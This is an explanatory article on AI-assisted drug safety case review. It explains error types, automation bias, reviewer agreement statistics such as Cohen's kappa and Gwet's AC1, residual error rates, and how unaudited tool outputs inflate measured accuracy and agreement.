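# Error rates and reviewer agreement when AI tools assist safety reviews

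## Safety case review and where AI tools enter it

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so regulators and drug companies keep collecting reports for as long as a medicine is on sale. The basic unit is the individual case safety report, or case report, which is a structured record of one patient's suspected adverse reaction to one or more medicines. Trained reviewers read each report, classify it and decide who needs to know about it.

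One drug regulator's database holds more than 28 million past reports and receives some 8,000 new ones a day, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). That guidance comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body whose working groups bring together regulators, companies and academics. Simple statistical software has helped review such reports for decades, and language models can now draft, translate, code and sort. Much of the language model use is still at the pilot stage, and companies may be relying largely on vendor software that has not been publicly described. Reviewing a tool's output is a different job from starting with a blank form, so the error rate of reviewers who use a tool can't be inferred from the error rate of reviewers working without one, or from that of the tool alone.

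### One case report, from intake to signal

In a fictional case, a pharmacist in Porto emails a drug company about a 71-year-old customer. The woman started the company's new blood-pressure tablet in March, and nine days later she felt faint and fell in her kitchen. Near the end of the email, the pharmacist adds that the woman spent the weekend in hospital and that she had started taking antibiotics two days before the fall.

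At intake, the first step, somebody has to recognise the email as a safety report. A report needs a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. According to the trade site Pharma Now's summary of the European rules, the reporting clock starts as soon as anyone at the company has that minimum, so a sales representative who reads the email and holds it for a week uses up a week of the reporting time. If nobody recognises the report, the case never reaches the later steps. The email is also in Portuguese, while the people who process it work in English. If *ficou internada* (she went into hospital) is translated as "she stayed in", the most important fact in the case is lost before anyone assesses it.

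Someone then checks for duplicates, because the woman's doctor may have reported the same fall to the national regulator. The European Medicines Agency's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* explains that published cases are also duplicated because companies that sell the same substance must each monitor the journals, and each reports the same patient. A missed duplicate counts a patient twice, and a false match removes a real patient from the count. Finding the pairs by hand is impractical because so few pairs are duplicates. In a database of a million reports, a tenth of which have a duplicate, CIOMS puts the chance that a random pair is a duplicate at one in ten million.

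Next, the reviewer codes the report, turning "felt faint and fell" into terms from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators use. MedDRA includes dizziness, presyncope, syncope and fall. More than one term may suit the same words, but the choice affects later searches. A colleague who pulls every report of syncope will not find a patient whose file lists only dizziness.

Seriousness has a technical meaning here, distinct from severity. Venugopal, in *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance*, gives the usual list of criteria: death, a threat to life, a new or longer hospital stay, disability, a birth defect, or another serious medical event. The weekend in hospital makes this case serious. In the European Union, a company has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 to report a non-serious one, so a reviewer who stops before the last paragraph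 of the email and ticks "non-serious" can delay the report by 75 days. If the woman had fallen outside the EU, the company would not have had to send a non-serious report to the European database.

Causality assessment judges how likely it is that a medicine caused the reported event. In this case, the nine-day interval fits the tablet and the two-day interval fits the antibiotic. The two medicines might also have interacted, and a woman of 71 can fall without either being the cause. Experts often disagree at this step, so a wrong answer is harder to identify than at the others. Still, a reviewer who writes "unrelated" without good reason gives everyone who later uses the assessment a reason to discount the medicine, and one who blames the tablet too readily contributes to a false alarm.

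The reviewer also writes a narrative, a prose account of the case in a paragraph or two. People who assess the drug months later may read the narrative and never see the email. If the narrative omits the antibiotic, they cannot know to suspect it. CIOMS wants these readers to know when software has generated a narrative from the coded fields, because they may weigh it differently from the reporter's own words.

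After a quality check, the case goes to regulators, and serious cases go on a faster schedule called expedited reporting. Most mistakes at this step involve sending the case late or to the wrong regulator, but the submission also contains any mistakes left from earlier steps.

The last step is signal detection. A signal is information that points to a possible new link between a medicine and a harm. Since the late 1990s, safety organisations have used statistics to flag a drug and an event that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. Specialists then investigate the flagged pairs. One misfiled fall hardly changes such a count, but a tool that misfiles every hospital stay mentioned late in an email can change it because its errors all push in the same direction.

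### Four arrangements of person and tool

A tool can enter this sequence in four ways, and the same software can serve in more than one of them.

An AI tool can draft while a person edits. One company described in the CIOMS guidance had GPT-4 extract information from source documents and pre-fill the case form, and people then checked every field. The average case held 69.4 data points, of which 2.4 needed manual correction. This low error rate makes checking harder, because reviewers have to stay alert through 67 correct entries to find the two or three wrong ones, and people miss very rare errors more readily than frequent ones. Another company introduced a translation assistant, starting with Portuguese, and had a human translator check every text. Fewer than 10% of the translations now need correction, and the team is considering checking only samples.

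A tool can also give a second opinion after a person has assessed the case. For example, a physician records that the tablet "possibly" caused the fall, and only then sees that the tool rated the link "probable". The case gets another review because the two ratings differ. This arrangement saves the physician no reading, since she completes her assessment before seeing the tool's rating.

When AI tools sort cases, people see only some of them. The regulator with 28 million reports runs software that groups suspected duplicates, picks one report to represent each group and flags the rest for exclusion from the statistics. CIOMS concedes that people cannot review and confirm this output as a whole, and that a solid quality-assurance plan was not yet in place. Reviewers can inspect the groups when they study a particular case series, which covers far fewer reports.

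In an early test, the algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports, but only 13% in a set of reports on biological medicines. Of the pairs it flagged, 95% in the first set and 100% in the second were correct. A reviewer who checked only the flagged pairs in the second set would therefore have found no errors, even though the algorithm had missed 87% of the known duplicate pairs. Later versions did much better in some evaluations.

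Finally, a tool can check the person's work. After the reviewer completes the form, a program compares it with the email and flags discrepancies, such as a hospital stay mentioned in the email when the seriousness box is empty. Simple versions of this are routine. The European Medicines Agency's *Detailed guide regarding EudraVigilance data management activities* describes quality measures for the EU's database of suspected reactions, including business rules that automatically test reports against pre-defined parameters. Such rules can catch a missing date but are unlikely to catch a wrong date that looks plausible.

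Guidance documents use other terms for the person's role. CIOMS follows the European Commission in defining human-in-the-loop to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and human-on-the-loop to mean that a person can intervene during its design and monitor its operation. Fully checking a pre-filled form is in-the-loop work, while occasionally auditing the duplicate-detection software would be on-the-loop. The definitions vary between sources and are too coarse for measuring errors. A reviewer who edits an AI draft and one who judges the case separately before comparing answers with the tool are both in the loop, but the two methods produce very different evidence about whether the reviewer or the tool was right.

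### Why the order matters

Suppose that a reviewer overlooks the hospital stay in one email out of ten, and that the tool does too. If they work separately, and their misses have nothing to do with each other, both overlook the same stay in about one email out of a hundred. In the other cases where one of them slips, the disagreement gives the slip away. Now let the reviewer read only the tool's summary. The pair overlooks at least one stay in ten, and they agree every time. (One in a hundred is optimistic, since a vaguely worded email is hard for person and tool alike.)

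In a middle case, the reviewer sees the tool's answer and then opens the email. She may well catch the mistake, but she reads with an answer already in mind, and people tend to give more weight to evidence that supports a first assumption. For the same reason, CIOMS prefers that the people who label cases for test sets work blind to the model under test. Experiments, rather than definitions of oversight, are needed to determine how strongly an early answer influences a trained reviewer.

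The order that protects independence also costs more, so a department under pressure has a reason to choose the other. In its background note to Working Group XIV, which wrote the 2025 guidance, CIOMS warned that automation focused only on efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people in the loop add.

### Unaudited output, and two kinds of error

An unaudited output is a tool output that enters the review without being checked against the source material by someone who judged independently of it. The tool might condense the earlier email from Porto to "A 71-year-old woman felt faint and fell nine days after starting treatment, and recovered at home."

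One reviewer finds the summary clear and ticks "non-serious" without opening the email. Her summary is unaudited, whether or not it is accurate, because nobody checked it against the email. A second reviewer reads the email first, notes her own answers, and then checks each line of the summary against the text. She finds that "at home" doesn't match the email and that the summary leaves out the hospital and the antibiotic. Both reviewers sign the same box on the same form, so an ordinary case file may not show whether the reviewer checked the summary.

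The first reviewer made an error of commission when she accepted the tool's false statement about where the woman recovered. She also made an error of omission by never considering the antibiotic, which the tool had left out. Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output over contrary evidence or to miss what the automation did not flag.

The two errors need different checks. A reviewer who looks in the email for support for each sentence of the summary will find the false sentences. Even if she does this carefully, she can still miss the antibiotic because no sentence in the summary mentions it. To find omissions, she has to start with the email and check whether its details appear in the summary. Generated text makes omissions harder to notice because a paragraph can be fluent and coherent even when it is incomplete.

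The way a reviewer uses a tool also affects the balance between errors of omission and commission. Tools that sort cases mostly lead to omissions, since a reviewer cannot object to a case she never sees. Tools that give a second opinion carry more risk of commission, because a reviewer may abandon a correct judgment when the tool disagrees. Tools that check a reviewer's work can lead to either error, since she may change a correct entry after a false alarm or take the absence of an alarm for approval.

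### The same structure in other review work

In mammography, the source is a set of breast X-rays. Software can mark suspicious areas before the radiologist looks or after she has recorded an opinion, and it can identify images that seem to need less attention. Recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark is an error of commission, and passing over an unmarked tumour is an error of omission. Similarly, a program may highlight some fields of view on a digital tissue slide, and the pathologist may or may not examine the rest. Mammography is easier to study in one respect, because a biopsy or a later cancer often shows whether the radiologist or the software was right, whereas the woman in Porto may never learn which medicine made her faint.

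Regulators' review of drug applications is closer to the case-report example, because the tool again gives the reader a summary of a long document. Venugopal describes a study in which Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the information in application review documents on how food affects a drug. Professionals at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously rated 85% of the summaries as factually consistent with a reference summary. This was a tool-alone study, one that scores the tool's outputs against experts with no person using the tool. The raters knew they were judging the summaries and had a reference text to compare them with. An FDA reviewer who gets a summary from Elsa, the agency's own AI assistant, has no such reference unless she reads the application.

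## How accuracy, agreement and error detection are calculated

Scoring a tool, a reviewer or the two working together requires a reference standard, the set of answers the evaluator counts as correct. Whether a report is serious is a yes-or-no question, so comparing a tool's answers with the reference standard sorts every report into one of four cells. Suppose a department receives 1,000 reports, 20 of which are truly serious, and a tool flags 46 as serious.

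| | Truly serious | Truly non-serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the report | 16 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) | 46 |
| Tool does not flag it | 4 (false negatives) | 950 (true negatives) | 954 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of serious reports that the tool flags: 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-serious reports that it leaves alone: 950 / (950 + 30) = 96.9%.
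- Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct: 16 / (16 + 30) = 35%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is high only when both are: 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 30 + 4) = 48%.

Computer scientists usually say "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value. *From narrative descriptions to MedDRA* (2016) uses both to evaluate MagiCoder, a program that proposes MedDRA terms for free-text descriptions of side effects. A false positive there is a term that doesn't fit the description, and a false negative is a term that a human expert would have chosen but the program missed. Specificity would be useless for this task because MedDRA has tens of thousands of terms and almost any program correctly leaves out nearly all of them.

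### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The tool in the table gets 966 of 1,000 right, or 96.6%. A program that labeled every report "non-serious" would get 980 right, or 98%, without finding any serious cases. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers within each class. It correctly ranks the tool higher, at 88% compared with 50% for the program.

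Accuracy can also mislead in causality assessment when one grade is much more common than the others. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 337 drug–event pairs on a scale from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". Experts had graded 60.8% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have been 60.8% accurate. The least accurate combination of model and prompt scored 58.3%. The most accurate scored 80.4%, but its F1 for "possible" was only 0.29.

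Positive predictive value has a different weakness because it depends on the share of reports that are serious. If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reviewed 500 serious and 500 non-serious reports, about 96% of its flags would be correct instead of 35%. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn drug-safety departments that a tool will look better in testing than in use if the test set has an unrealistic balance of classes or lacks difficult positive cases.

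*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes RARE25, a competition for endoscopy software that detects early abnormal growth in the gullet. The organisers kept positive images as rare in the test set as they are in practice. At settings sensitive enough to catch nearly all the growths, every team's positive predictive value was below 4%, which means more than 24 false alarms for each real finding.

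### Agreement between two reviewers

A safety department rarely has a reference standard for its daily work, but it can have two reviewers assess the same reports separately and count how often they agree. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, both reviewers mark 10 as serious, each marks another 15 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 960. They give the same answer on 970 reports, so the percentage agreement is 97%.

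Most of that agreement would have come about even if neither had read a report. Each reviewer marks 25 reports, or 2.5%. Two people who each picked 2.5% of the reports at random would agree on 95.1% of them, almost always because neither had picked the report. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the reviewers got beyond that point:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If the reviewers mark shares p₁ and p₂ of the reports as serious, then e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Cohen defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if both reviewers kept their own rates but chose independently on every report. In the example, κ = (0.97 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.38.

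κ is lower because serious reports are rare. If, in a different batch, both reviewers marked 485 reports, neither marked another 485, and they again disagreed on 30, percentage agreement would still be 97%. But the agreement expected by chance would be only 50%, and κ would be 0.94. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but κ was 0.00 because nearly every model had received the same score.

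Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and many regard it as a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues' reply that no measure easily shows high reliability when the subjects are nearly all alike. Their reply seems right for safety reports, because if 96 reports in 100 plainly describe nothing serious, agreement on those 96 reveals very little about the reviewers' judgment.

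### What Gwet's AC1 does differently

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a coefficient that would avoid the paradox. It has the same form as κ, with a different quantity for chance:

AC1 = (a − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2p(1 − p)

and p is the average share of reports that the two reviewers mark as serious. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, set out the reasoning behind it. Gwet supposes that raters are certain about some cases and flip a fair coin on others, so that when at least one of them is flipping, their answers match half the time. Nobody can observe which cases those are. Gwet therefore estimates their share from the balance of the answers, as 4p(1 − p), on the idea that an even split hints at guessing and a lopsided one doesn't. Half of that is γ. In the example γ is 0.049, and AC1 is 0.97.

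For a given percentage agreement, κ falls and AC1 rises as a class gets rarer. Vach and Gerke point out that γ is the rate at which two raters with the same p would *disagree* by chance, which makes it odd to subtract γ from their agreement.

Suppose the reviewers in the safety example again mark 25 reports each as serious, but never the same report. They then agree that 950 reports are non-serious and don't agree on any serious report. κ is slightly below zero, while AC1 is 0.95.

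*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many coefficients across a million two-by-two tables and judged κ a poor estimator of agreement and AC1 a good one. But the paper's benchmark was Holley and Guilford's G, which for yes-or-no ratings is the percentage of agreements minus the percentage of disagreements. AC1 stays near percentage agreement, so it was bound to do well against that benchmark.

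Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. In their data, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, κ was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. But one evaluator classified no trials as community-randomised, while the other two classified four and six that way. The three therefore never all agreed that a trial had randomised communities, so the κ near zero seems to reflect fairly how well they recognised such trials.

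A better argument for AC1 is that it often varied less from sample to sample than several kappa estimators in simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026). This stability is useful with small samples and skewed classes, provided the reader wants to know something close to percentage agreement.

### Which figure a safety department needs

In the example the department wants to know something else, namely whether a serious report would get the same treatment on a different reviewer's desk. The difference is between a 15-day deadline and a 90-day one. The figure for this is agreement on the serious class:

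2 × both / (2 × both + only the first + only the second) = 20 / (20 + 15 + 15) = 40%

When one reviewer marks a report as serious, the other does so in 40% of cases. The same formula gives 98.5% agreement on the non-serious class. It is also the formula for F1, with one reviewer's labels treated as the reference standard.

The same 1,000 pairs of answers give 97%, 0.97, 0.38 and 40%. The two high figures come almost entirely from the 960 reports that neither reviewer thought serious. The two low figures are close because, when both reviewers mark the same share p of reports as serious, κ equals the agreement on the serious class corrected for chance, (0.40 − p) / (1 − p). κ is therefore a reasonable summary if there is room for only one number, but publishing all four counts is better because readers can then calculate whichever figure they need.

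In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of scientific peer review, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the criticisms and AI tools wrote the others. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms separately.

| Was the criticism correct? | Criticisms | Agreement | κ | AC1 |
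|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Written by AI tools | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| All | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low κ values to the paradox and use AC1 as their main measure. They call the AC1 values "almost perfect", a label from the scale Landis and Koch devised for κ in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-off points were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1 because AC1 is nearly always larger than κ.

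The published figures also allow an estimate of how often the two scientists agreed on the rarer answer, "incorrect". If they were about equally strict, they agreed on that answer only about 20% of the time for criticisms written by people, and a little over half the time for those written by AI tools. κ differs greatly between the two groups, as it should, but AC1 hardly differs, so a reader who had only AC1 would miss that these experts seldom agreed on which of their colleagues' criticisms were wrong.

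### Several reviewers and ordered answers

Fleiss' κ extends the idea to three or more reviewers by comparing every pair of them. If n reviewers judge a report and nⱼ of them choose category j, their agreement on that report is

Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

with the sum running over the categories. Three reviewers who split two to one form three pairs, of which one agrees, so the result is 1/3. The average over all reports is a. Chance agreement is e = Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all answers, from all reviewers together, that fall in category j. The final step is the same as before, (a − e) / (1 − e).

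AC1 calculates chance agreement from the reviewers' pooled rates, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's own rate. The pooled and individual rates are close when the reviewers are about equally strict, and differ more when one of them marks far more reports than the others. AC1 also extends to several reviewers and k categories, with chance agreement γ = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (k − 1), where pⱼ is the pooled rate for category j.

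Causality grades have an order, which ordinary κ ignores. It counts "probable" against "possible" as just as bad as "certain" against "unlikely". Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses. Under the common quadratic scheme, which *PrivDev* (2026) writes out for a weighted version of AC1, the credit is

w = 1 − (steps apart / largest possible number of steps)²

On a four-grade scale, answers one step apart receive a credit of 0.89, two steps 0.56 and three steps 0. The analyst totals the credit the reviewers received and the credit expected by chance, with chance defined as in Cohen's κ, and puts the two totals into the same formula.

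Ha and colleagues left the two grades for reports that an assessor cannot classify out of their weighted κ, because those grades have no place in the order. Their most accurate combination had an ordinary κ of 0.64 and a weighted κ of 0.82. Whether near misses deserve so much credit depends on what the department does with the grades. If it follows up every "possible" report and files every "unlikely" one, a quadratic score gives 89% credit for grading a "possible" report as "unlikely", the only near miss that stops a case from being followed up.

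### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so the two who disagreed on 30 reports made at least 30 errors between them. They may also both be wrong on some of the 970 reports where they agreed, for example because both stopped reading before the mention of a hospital stay. If 12 of the 960 reports that neither reviewer marked as serious were in fact serious, none of the agreement figures above would change. Reviewers can miss the same things because they had the same training or read the same tool's summary.

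A tool can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Ha and colleagues ran each model five times on the same material. Their most accurate combination gave nearly the same grades every time, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.915 across the runs, but it differed from the experts on about a fifth of the pairs, so it was mostly repeating the same mistakes.

Accuracy is often measured against answers that reviewers agreed on. The reference standard in that study was the majority vote of three experts who graded the pairs separately, with a fourth deciding where there was no majority. In a first pilot round, the experts fell short of the required agreement and had to discuss how to read the criteria. In the main round, their Fleiss' κ was 0.76. A model's answer that matched an outvoted expert's counted as wrong, even if that expert had understood the case better than the other two.

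### From the tool's errors to the errors that remain

Assisted review involves three separate quantities that people easily run together. The tool's error rate, t, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's error detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that she notices and corrects. The residual error rate, R, is the share of final decisions that are wrong after she has finished. To get from the first two to R, an evaluator also needs i, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones:

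R = t(1 − d) + (1 − t)i

The first term covers the tool's errors that slip through, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer introduces.

The tool in the opening table made 34 errors in 1,000 reports, so t is 3.4%. Suppose its reviewer removes 24 of the 30 false flags, restores one of the four missed serious reports, and adds two false flags. Then d is 25/34, or 74%, and i is 2/966, or 0.2%. Nine of the tool's errors remain and the reviewer has added two, so R is 11/1,000, or 1.1%.

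Three of the 20 serious reports still leave the department classified as non-serious, although the result looks good. The reviewer caught 80% of the false flags but only 25% of the missed serious reports. This gap is plausible because only a flag gives her a reason to open the source. The formula also works within one class, and a safety department should want to see the residual error rate, R, for serious reports alone. For these reports, t is 20%, d is 25%, i is zero and R is 15%.

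Review helps only if the reviewer removes more errors than she introduces, that is, if td is greater than (1 − t)i. If a tool is wrong once in 100 outputs and the reviewer catches half of its errors, she cancels the benefit by spoiling slightly more than 0.5% of the correct outputs. A better tool doesn't necessarily lower R in proportion, because d can change along with t. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. A detection rate measured on an error-prone tool may therefore be too high for a more accurate successor.

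Counting corrections doesn't reveal the tool's error rate, because the count leaves out errors that reviewers missed. The CIOMS guidance describes a company whose staff corrected an average of 2.4 of 69.4 data points per case. Assuming all their corrections were right, if staff found 80% of the errors, the average draft contained 3.0 and 0.6 went uncorrected. If they found half, it contained 4.8 and 2.4 went uncorrected.

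Measuring d requires knowing where the errors are, which usually means planting them. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tests automatic detectors of mistakes in data taken from scientific papers. Wrong values in real literature aren't labelled, so the researchers built an artificial literature in which they knew every error. One of their checks caught 82% of the errors in records that contained the extra figures it needed. Only 40% of the records did, so the check caught 33% of all errors. The same multiplication applies to even a careful reviewer who checks only 40% of cases against the source.

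The detection rate also depends on the kind of error planted, and planting only glaring errors inflates it. When the researchers corrupted single values in a set of real measurements, the alarm caught a value stored under the wrong measurement condition, which was far outside the expected range, but missed a value copied from the neighbouring cell of a table.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

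Every measure so far counts a missed serious report and a false flag as one error each, or leaves one of the two out. In practice a false flag costs a reviewer some minutes, and a missed serious report can delay a warning by weeks. The simplest remedy is to choose a weight w for a missed serious report, relative to a false flag, and calculate

weighted loss = w × missed serious reports + false flags

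The tool in the opening table misses four serious reports and raises 30 false flags. A more cautious tool that misses one serious report and raises 80 false flags makes more errors (81 against 34) and has a lower F1 (32% against 48%). With w set to 20, though, its loss is 100, while the first tool's is 110. The two losses are equal when w is about 17, so the cautious tool is better if missing a serious report is worse than about 17 unnecessary checks.

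Statistics can't determine that weight, and departments will disagree about it. Noren and colleagues recommend setting cost-sensitive targets, so that a tool's measured performance matches its value in operation. It makes sense to fix w before seeing the results and to publish the raw counts with the weighted figure, because anyone who can choose the weight afterwards can usually make their preferred tool score best. The same weights can also be applied to the errors that remain after review.

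### Confidence intervals

The sensitivity of 80% in the opening example rests on 20 serious reports. Another 20 might have given a rather different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different. For a proportion p from n cases, the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the textbook "plus or minus" formula, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

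with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 out of 20 it runs from 58% to 92%. For the specificity, which rests on 980 reports, it runs from 95.7% to 97.8%. A test on 1,000 reports can thus say a lot about the harmless ones and very little about the dangerous ones, and the number of rare cases is also what determines how large an audit has to be.

The 40% agreement on the serious class is also imprecise because it was calculated from only the 40 reports that at least one reviewer marked as serious. Its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 57%. In Ha and colleagues' study, the F1 of 0.79 for "certain" was calculated from only five drug-event pairs.

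For κ, F1 and other measures that aren't simple proportions, analysts often use a bootstrap. They redraw the sample thousands of times with replacement, recalculate the measure each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Kim and colleagues redrew whole papers, 10,000 times, because one scientist's verdicts on the criticisms of a single paper tend to be correlated. The same approach suits case reports that list several drugs, since one misread date can distort every causality grade in the report. Treating those grades as independent makes the interval too narrow.

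Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that the variance formula in SPSS and other widely used packages is not valid for building confidence intervals around Fleiss' κ. Even a valid interval can be too wide to support a conclusion. For the κ of 0.04 that Zec and colleagues offered as evidence of the paradox, the 95% interval ran from −1 to 1.

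## How unaudited tool outputs distort the measures

Measures of accuracy and agreement assume independent judgments. Agreement between two reviewers is evidence that they are right only if they didn't both get the answer from the same source. Measuring sensitivity requires a reference standard made without the tool, and someone must have read the reports the tool did not flag. When nobody audits the tool's outputs, these assumptions fail, but the results don't show it because the measures can still be calculated and usually look better than before.

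### Two reviewers and one tool

Suppose two reviewers sort reports into two equally common classes. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of the reports and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ, which is agreement corrected for chance, is 0.36.

Now give both reviewers the same tool, which is also 80% accurate and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. On each report, each reviewer has a 70% chance of copying the tool's answer and otherwise judges as before. Each is still right 80% of the time. But on 49% of the reports (0.7 × 0.7) both have copied, so they are bound to agree, and they share the tool's error rate of 20%. On the other 51% their answers are as independent as ever. Therefore

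agreement = 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.68 = 84%

both wrong = 0.49 × 0.20 + 0.51 × 0.04 = 12%

κ rises to 0.67 and disagreement falls to 16%. A department that tracked only κ would conclude that its reviewers had improved, when in fact they are exactly as accurate as before and double review has become much worse at exposing errors. Without the tool, if the first reviewer was wrong, the second disagreed with her 80% of the time. With it, the second disagrees 41% of the time. Among the reports on which the two agree, the share of wrong answers goes up from 6% to 14%.

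In the model, reviewers copy at random. Real reviewers probably copy more when a case is hard, and if the tool also fails on hard cases, they will share more errors than the model predicts. They may also notice absurd answers and copy less when the tool is wrong, which would reduce the number of errors they share.

Reviewers are not fully independent even to begin with. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 that failures should coincide because some inputs are hard for everyone. Vaguely worded emails are hard for safety reviewers in the same way.

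The loss can be expressed as an effective number of reviewers. If k reviewers make errors whose average pairwise correlation is φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. In the model φ is 0.49, so the two reviewers are worth 1.3. Hiring more people doesn't help much, because the formula never exceeds 1/φ, which is about two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference standard. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges with the same accuracy. Shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on a pair, explained only about 7% of the panel's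 shortfall in accuracy. The judges were models rather than people, and many of the sentence pairs divide human readers, so the exact figures won't carry over to a safety department.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In its main part, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes from a fixed list. Workers who saw no suggestions unanimously assigned 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Schroeder and colleagues are right that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises their measured reliability, although themes are a matter of interpretation and trained safety reviewers might resist the suggestions more.

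Independence can also fail in the opposite direction, when the tool answers second and has access to the person's answer. This produces high agreement with very little checking. Amoei and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

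### When the tool helps to set the correct answers

Incorporation bias arises when the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity, and that it often occurs when the standard depends on clinical judgment, because clinicians use the test to reach the diagnosis. The related diagnostic review bias arises when the people who set the standard know the test's result and search harder where it was positive.

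To illustrate how large the effect might be, suppose the reviewers in the model label a test set for the same tool, whose true accuracy is 80%.

| Who sets the reference standard | Tool's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who has not seen the tool's answers | 68% |
| Majority of three such reviewers | 74% |
| One reviewer who copies the tool 70% of the time | 90% |
| Majority of three such reviewers | 96% |

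When the tool is scored against reviewers who haven't seen its answers, it looks less accurate than it is, because it loses credit whenever it is right and the reviewer is wrong. Adding more of these blind reviewers cancels some of their errors and improves the estimate of the tool's accuracy. If the reviewers have seen the tool's answers, adding more of them makes the estimate worse. Each agrees with a wrong answer from the tool 76% of the time, so a majority of three agrees with it 85% of the time.

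Schroeder and colleagues measured the inflation directly. They scored GPT-4's labels against the majority vote of unassisted workers and got an average F1 of 0.47. The same labels scored 0.79 against workers who had seen them as suggestions. The score for Llama, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's F1 on one theme, health education and support, rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

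The findings also changed. Workers with GPT-4's suggestions found 19 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, compared with four found by unassisted workers. A tool that overuses one MedDRA term could similarly inflate the count behind a drug-safety signal.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) uses the term "rubber-stamp effect" for automation bias in people who verify AI proposals under time pressure. One alternative it describes is blind labelling, which CIOMS prefers.

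A tool's output can contaminate the measures even if no one looks at it. *False Confidence* (2026) tested a program that outlines the bones of the neck on 76 scans. Its outlines had an average overlap score of 0.897 with outlines by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The same outlines scored 0.973 against those of another program that had learned partly from the same expert labels, because the two programs shared errors. Using the second program's outlines as the standard also shrank the gap between the best and worst age groups from 2.7 points to 0.6. But scores within each age group varied much less, so the trend across ages stood out more clearly even though it was smaller.

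Sometimes the tool's own output helps determine the answer it is scored against. A commentary on a veterinary X-ray study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects that the study defined each finding as normal or abnormal by the median opinion of the participating radiologists and the AI under test. The AI's opinion carried substantial weight because each case had fewer than six radiologists on average.

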